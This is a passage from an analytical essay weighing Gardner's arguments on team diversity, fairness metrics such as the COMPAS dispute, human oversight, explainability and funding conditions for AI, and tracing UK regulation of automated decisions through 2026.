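The oversight claim is probably true in a modest form. Different people notice somewhat different faults, but nobody has yet shown that a mixed team releases a less biased product.

### Who chooses the problems

The claim that homogeneous teams work on a narrow range of problems has the best support, though most of it comes from outside AI. Rembrand Koning and two colleagues classified 441,504 US medical patents by whether they focused on women's or men's health. Koning reports in The Conversation that women's inventions were 35% more likely than men's to benefit women's health. He says that male researchers have historically ignored conditions such as endometriosis. Women made up 12.8% of the US inventors who received patents in 2020.

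The same study partly supports the oversight claim. According to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, female inventors were also more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently, such as whether a drug has worse side effects in women. Gardner wanted AI developers to test their systems in the same way.

Patents show what people chose to invent, so they can't show what would happen if the make-up of an existing team changed. A woman who joins a project after the funder has approved its aims has little say over which problem it addresses. If the benefit comes from choosing the problem, it depends on women leading projects, and a policy of hiring more women may not be enough.

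Research topics also differ by sex. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) examined three journals in library and information science and found significant differences in 14 of 17 topics. Women more often wrote about health information and school libraries, while men more often wrote about search models and algorithms. But men were also over-represented in information ethics, which is not what one would expect from Gardner's argument.

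Homogeneous teams do not always choose narrow problems, either. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) found that teams made up only of computer scientists account for a growing share of AI research on societal questions, including gender and race. The study looked at team members' academic disciplines, not their sex or ethnicity, so it is only indirect evidence against Gardner's argument.

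### Why few women build AI

Gardner believed that men had pushed women out of computing, so she rejected the usual remedies. "Women don't need fixing," she told Response-ability.tech. She wanted people to ask instead why there are so many men in technology and why they stay. She pointed out that other sciences had improved their gender balance while computer science's was getting worse, which suggests that the problem is computing rather than women's attitude to science. She saw the field's culture even in small things, such as its having "tool boxes, instead of sewing boxes".

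The funding paper similarly argues, drawing on Iris Bohnet's book *What Works*, that programmes to encourage women can add to their workload without changing the structures that exclude them.

There is some evidence of unfair treatment. Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022) found in *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech* that employers expected female programmers to perform worse than male ones, although both performed equally well. Female employers held this belief most strongly. The mistaken expectation supports Gardner's view that institutions need fixing, but its strength among women is hard to reconcile with her picture of a "safe space" that men defend against women.

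The strongest objection is that women being pushed out can explain how computing became male without explaining why it stays that way. Many women may never enter the field, because they prefer other work or because somebody steered them away at school. Reforming workplaces would do little for them directly. Gardner gave no figures in the interview for how many women leave computing and how many never start, and the right remedy depends heavily on those numbers.

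The UK government is trying to act on both. According to Digital Watch's *UK launches taskforce to boost women in tech*, ministers have set up a taskforce under the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, to help women enter the industry, stay in it and move into leadership roles.

### From recruitment to funding conditions

By 2020 Gardner wanted regulation that required diverse teams, in addition to the representative recruitment she had called for at the Reactor. She argued that it would "stimulate innovation", and the patent evidence gives that argument some support. The same rule is harder to defend as a way to remove bias, because the women in Cowgill's experiment wrote code as biased as the men's. It would also require people to disclose personal characteristics. Magalhães and colleagues collected this information anonymously and after the task, because they thought it wrong to expect people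 to reveal their sexual orientation on request.

Gardner's most developed remedy was to attach conditions to research funding. She had sat on a panel for the Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award, according to Finding Ada. In the interview, she complained that grant applicants did not seem to have to address a lack of diversity in their team, break down their data by group or make their tools explainable.

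The funding paper's answer is the Trustworthy AI Statement, a section of the application form in which applicants would cover eight points:

- why AI is the right approach to the problem
- how people from under-represented groups will have equal and meaningful opportunities to take part
- what different groups stand to gain or lose
- where the data come from, whom they represent and how the project will protect them
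- how the project will test for bias, reduce it and keep monitoring it
- how people will be able to explain the system's behaviour
- a commitment to report data and results separately by gender, age and race
- who will govern the system's development and use

Only the second point is about who works on the project, and it calls for opportunities rather than any particular mix of people. In the interview, Gardner had said that if homogeneous groups want the money, "they're going to have to have diverse groups". The paper is milder, and most of the statement would be worth having even if the make-up of teams made no difference to bias. Judging by Cowgill's results, the point about data is the most likely to reduce bias.

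Gardner and colleagues based their proposal on an existing requirement. Applicants to the Global Challenges Research Fund and the Newton Fund, two large British research programmes, had to write up to 3,500 characters on how their project would reduce gender inequality, and a weak answer could lead to rejection. Under their proposal, AI funders could likewise reject an application if it had no statement or if reviewers expected the project to produce unfair outcomes for some groups.

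Review panels would need to be diverse and have some training in AI ethics to judge the statements. Grant managers would then check whether project teams kept their promises. The paper also proposes Trustworthy AI boards, within one funder or shared by several, to write guidance, comment on shortlisted proposals, monitor projects and hear from whistleblowers.

Gardner and colleagues expected readers to doubt that a box on a form could change much, so they gave the example of orchestras. They write that only 5% of orchestra players were women before 1970, and that the share rose to 35% after orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen.

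The comparison has three weaknesses. The rise took many years, so it doesn't show how much was due to the screens and how much to other changes for women musicians in that time. A screen also hides the candidate's sex, so judges can't act on a prejudice, whereas a Trustworthy AI Statement relies on applicants to do what they have written. And even if screens explain the whole rise, this only shows how to hire more women. The musical equivalent of Gardner's premise is that a mixed orchestra plays better, and the rise is not evidence of that.

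In the same passage, the paper rejects unconscious-bias training on the grounds that it does not reduce bias or change behaviour. Cowgill's experiment is consistent with this. Reminders about bias made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Yet Gardner and colleagues also trace many of AI's problems to unconscious bias "at all stages of the AI lifecycle". The experiment does not support that diagnosis, since engineers with less implicit bias did no better.

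If most engineers ignore advice on how to reduce bias, applicants may well describe good methods and then not use them. Gardner and colleagues recognised this danger and called it "ethics-washing". They also worried that researchers unfamiliar with AI ethics would find the statement a burden and apply to funders who didn't ask for one. They replied that even a poor statement leaves a record that someone can audit later. That record only helps if grant managers and boards actually audit it, and they accepted that auditing would be expensive and that funders might never do more than collect the statements.

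## What makes an automated decision fair

Anyone who audits an AI project has to know what a fair system would look like. Gardner never published a single definition, but in the 2020 interview and the 2021 funding paper she asked for six things:

- A justified use: the developer can show that AI is the right way to tackle the problem.
- Disaggregated evaluation: the developer reports accuracy and errors separately for each group, such as by sex, age and ethnicity.
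- An explanation: people can find out how the system arrived at its answer.
- A human in the loop: a person reviews the output and has the power to overrule it.
- Monitoring: somebody keeps checking the system after it goes into use.
- Redress: people whom the system has wronged can challenge the decision and have it put right.

Half of these conditions apply after the developer has sold the software. Gardner told Response-ability.tech that the same algorithm can produce very different outcomes in different cultural settings, so careful development isn't enough if the customer uses the system carelessly.

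### When measures of fairness conflict

Reporting results by group requires choosing which results to compare. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk.

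The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. The conflict is arithmetical and arises whenever two groups reoffend at different rates. For example, a tool might catch 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, it also meets the kind of equality Northpointe defended.

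| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who would never have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get a bad score as a similar person in group B. In general, if p is the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of reoffenders the tool catches and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

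false-positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

The developer could make the error rates match instead. Suppose that in each group the tool still flags 60% of reoffenders but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Then 75% of flagged people in group A reoffend, compared with only 56% in group B, so a flag is weaker evidence against someone in group B.

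Another definition of fairness comes from *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* (2022), which describes equal treatment as giving every group the same chance of a desirable outcome. The imaginary tool also fails this test, because it flags half of group A and under a third of group B. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* lists four established measures and optimises for "equalized odds", which requires a tool to catch the same share of true cases and wrongly flag the same share of non-cases in every group.

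Disaggregated figures reveal this conflict, but they don't determine which measure should govern. That depends largely on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a judge keeps them in jail, a false positive deprives someone of their freedom, and there is a good case for ProPublica's measure. If a flag leads only to an offer of drug treatment, a false positive does much less harm, and it matters more that a flag indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. The value of p may also be wrong, because ProPublica and Northpointe could only count reoffending that came to official attention, so heavier policing of one group would inflate its figure.

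In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that fairness should not be judged by the algorithm's own decisions. They defend the use of medical algorithms that work better for disadvantaged patients than for others, even though these would count as unfair by standard measures. Gardner and colleagues let grant applicants choose their own metrics and fairness tests but asked them to explain the choice, which puts it on record.

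### Finding bias before and after launch

As an example of successful monitoring, Gardner described a US algorithm for managing hospital beds. She said its makers had tried hard to avoid bias, but it discriminated against Black and Asian patients until the hospital noticed and corrected it. She didn't name the hospital, but the closest match is a project at University of Chicago Medicine, which the physician Marshall Chin describes in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*.

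A hospital wanted to shorten stays, so its analysts built a model to predict which patients could go home early. A case manager could then clear any obstacles to their discharge. Adding the patient's zip code made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the hospital would have given the extra help mostly to affluent White patients.

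If this is the case Gardner meant, she misremembered an important detail. Chin says the analysts were horrified by what "would've happened", which implies that they caught the problem during development. That makes the case an example of checking results by group before launch. It also shows that a more accurate model can be less fair. As one remedy, Chin suggests changing the thresholds so that groups receive equal resources, which means choosing another measure of fairness.

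*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, provides better evidence for monitoring. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors were badly placed to notice this because they see alerts one patient at a time, so somebody has to look at the totals.

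### Whether a person can correct the software

Gardner distrusted the reassurance that a human makes the final decision, because staff may default to the algorithm. She wanted "a machine in the loop", with people making the decisions.

Experiments support her suspicion. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in clinics.

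Training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong automated advice. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI. But doctors in a further experiment did about as badly when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert. The problem may therefore be how people take advice in general, rather than the special trust in algorithms that Gardner described.

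Letting a person overrule the software can also make decisions worse. In a trial with 50 doctors and six written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If fairness requires that a person can overrule the software, patients may sometimes get less accurate decisions. A human decision-maker might still be worth having, even one who doesn't catch the software's errors, because somebody must answer for the decision.

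Gardner's more specific worry was that junior doctors who defer to software may never reach a senior doctor's level. Her example was probably a February 2019 study from Guangzhou, China. Quartz's *China has produced another study showing the potential of AI* reports that the system matched or beat two groups of junior doctors, and some senior groups on certain conditions. Healthcare IT News describes the system as "nearly as reliable" as the more senior doctors overall. The study compared diagnoses, so it could not show what happens to junior doctors who rely on the system for years.

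Researchers now call this "never-skilling", which means failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from deskilling, the loss of an ability somebody already has. There is little evidence, and most of it concerns deskilling. Sánchez found only one direct study in doctors. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced specialists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards.

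That is a large fall, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it shows lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

An experiment outside medicine put people in a position more like a trainee's. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 maths problems did better on them than a control group. On three further problems without AI, they did worse than the control group and gave up more often. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the AI group could include people who never knew how to do the problems and had submitted the AI's answers. Gardner's concern is reasonable, but none of these studies followed trainee doctors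 to see whether they became good senior doctors.

### Whether developers can explain AI

In 2020 Gardner said that the "black box" argument had been "pretty much debunked" and that people could no longer hide behind it. Her claim is true of simple models. In a generalised additive model, for instance, the prediction is a sum of separate contributions from each input, so a person can see how much age or blood pressure contributed.

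Developers of complex models often use a second method to explain a prediction after the model has made it. Sánchez points out that these explanations are approximations that do not reproduce the model's internal computation. A small change in the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may also make doctors trust a system more without helping them spot its mistakes. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still described AI systems as opaque and used the term "black box".

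Gardner had softened her position somewhat by 2021. The funding paper told applicants to avoid systems whose behaviour nobody could explain, but allowed such systems with "a full justification". That exception would be pointless if developers could explain everything.

She was more convincing when she called the argument an excuse. Organisations often withhold explanations they could give, usually citing commercial secrecy. And some useful explanations don't require anyone to look inside the model. In 2019 Women Leading in AI asked public bodies to tell people what would have to change for them to get a different outcome. A developer can often find this out by changing one input at a time and running the model again, though this doesn't show whether the rule behind the outcome is reasonable.

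### Grades, visas and street lights

In her September 2020 article *Don't write off algorithms*, Gardner supported using AI for street lighting and power-line inspection but thought it was not yet good enough to decide grades and visas. A wrong grade can make someone lose a university place, which is more serious than the nuisance of a badly controlled street light.

Three British cases had just come to a head:

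- **Ofqual.** The pandemic had cancelled exams, so the regulator calculated A-level grades in England from teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to favour private schools. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days.
- **Visas.** The Home Office sorted applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and gave red cases more scrutiny. It suspended the tool in August 2020 after campaigners brought a legal challenge. Gardner and colleagues refer to a "judgement", but the Home Office gave way before the court heard the case.
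- **South Wales Police.** Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's live facial recognition. In July Gardner had mentioned a failed legal challenge to the technology in Cardiff and predicted that one would eventually succeed. Bridges won on appeal the next month. The Court of Appeal said officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. It did not find that the software was biased.

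These cases support Gardner's caution more than her diagnosis. Better technology would not have fixed the grades, because no algorithm can determine how a pupil would have done in an exam that never took place. The Home Office chose to have the visa tool use nationality. South Wales Police had failed to check their software for bias, and the court did not accept that having officers review each match made up for that.

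High stakes don't rule out AI, either. Gardner and colleagues count diagnosis as high risk, yet Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with more than 105,000 participants. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Unlike with the grades, somebody tested the system properly on the task before relying on it.

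### Labels, assessments and the decision to stop

People can't challenge a decision if they don't know that software was involved. The Black woman in Gardner's heart-attack example might have a right to redress and not know to use it. Gardner's answer was the AI Infomark, a label on any government app, website or document that uses AI, linking to information on how the system works and what its risks are. She hoped that people would see the same mark everywhere, realise how common AI was and start asking questions. They might equally stop noticing it, as many do with cookie notices. The mark would be most useful on a letter about a decision, because the reader would have a reason to follow the link.

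The Infomark discloses that AI is present, and does not certify that it is any good. Women Leading in AI had proposed a mark of quality as well. According to Best Practice AI, the network's ten recommendations of 2019 included:

- regulating the deployment of AI in a similar way to medicines
- a regulator to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines
- a "Certificate of Fairness", with a kite mark to display it
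- compulsory algorithmic impact assessments for systems that significantly affect individuals
- a duty on public bodies to tell people when a machine makes certain decisions about them
- reduced liability for companies that hold the certificate

Most of the others dealt with retraining and skills. The offer of reduced liability fits badly with the rest, because it would encourage companies to apply for certificates but could make it harder for a person harmed by a certified system to get compensation. The COMPAS dispute is also a problem for the certificate, because an industry body would have to choose one measure of fairness, and some certified systems would fail the other measures.

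An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented review of whom a system may harm and how. It should continue after launch, because a system that works in one place may fail in another. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2022 that police and courts carry out a new assessment whenever they use a tool in a new context or for a new purpose, according to AIhub's *new technologies in the justice system* (2022).

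P7003, the standard on algorithmic bias that Gardner helped to draft, centred on a risk analysis of this kind. The draft she described included a go/no-go decision, which required developers who could not make the system ethical to decide not to deploy it. Without that step, a team can record every risk and then launch anyway. West Midlands Police made a similar choice in 2020 when, on the advice of its ethics committee, it suspended a system for predicting serious violence.

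### Whether regulation slows innovation

Gardner argued that regulation can inspire innovation, because developers have to be more inventive to build AI that is good and ethical. She was replying to the usual objection that all this takes time and money, and that useful products will arrive late or not at all. She and her colleagues added that in fields such as medicine, companies with auditable evidence of trustworthiness would have an advantage over their competitors.

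This is only a partial answer. Rules can steer inventive people towards safer products and still reduce the total number of products, and a small company will find an audit harder to afford than a large one. The competitive advantage also depends on whether buyers can tell a trustworthy system from a badly tested one. Gardner's distinction between street lights and visas suggests a better answer, which is to put the heavy requirements only on systems that can seriously harm people.

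She also thought that industry lobbying could leave a law with nothing to enforce, citing New York City as an example. The original 2017 bill would have required city agencies to publish the source code of systems that make decisions about people. The version that passed instead set up a task force to make recommendations. Gardner said the task force achieved nothing in its first year because its requests for information were met with intellectual property claims. Its members did complain publicly that the city would not tell them enough about the systems it used. "Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since the task force published a report in 2019, but it never had the power to make an agency disclose anything.

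### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The IEEE published P7003 in January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard. Gardner had argued that standards like this need regulation and certification, so that an auditor can ask a company "have you really done that?"

Britain has also adopted something like the information page behind the Infomark. Public bodies publish transparency records that describe what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. The Lords committee wanted these to be compulsory in the justice system. In 2024 the government made them compulsory for central departments, but not for police forces. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The records are on a government website, so somebody who receives a decision still has to know to look there.

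UK law on automated decisions has become looser in one respect. Article 22 of the data protection rules used to allow software alone to make significant decisions only for a contract, with legal authorisation or with the person's explicit consent. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains that the bill removed this general restriction. Organisations must instead let people make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In June 2025 the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act, which keeps the old restriction for sensitive data such as health records.

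Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections", Computer Weekly reported. But the Act also addresses Gardner's worry that, under the old wording, an organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The effect of this change depends largely on what counts as meaningful, which ministers have the power to define.

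The Joint Committee's September 2026 report is much closer to what Gardner wanted. In the report's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for a single AI regulator, prior approval for some high-risk systems and a duty to disclose when and how systems that significantly affect people use AI. It also says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. It wants fewer requirements for low-risk systems, and wants developers to take more of the responsibility they now pass on to their customers.

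The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.
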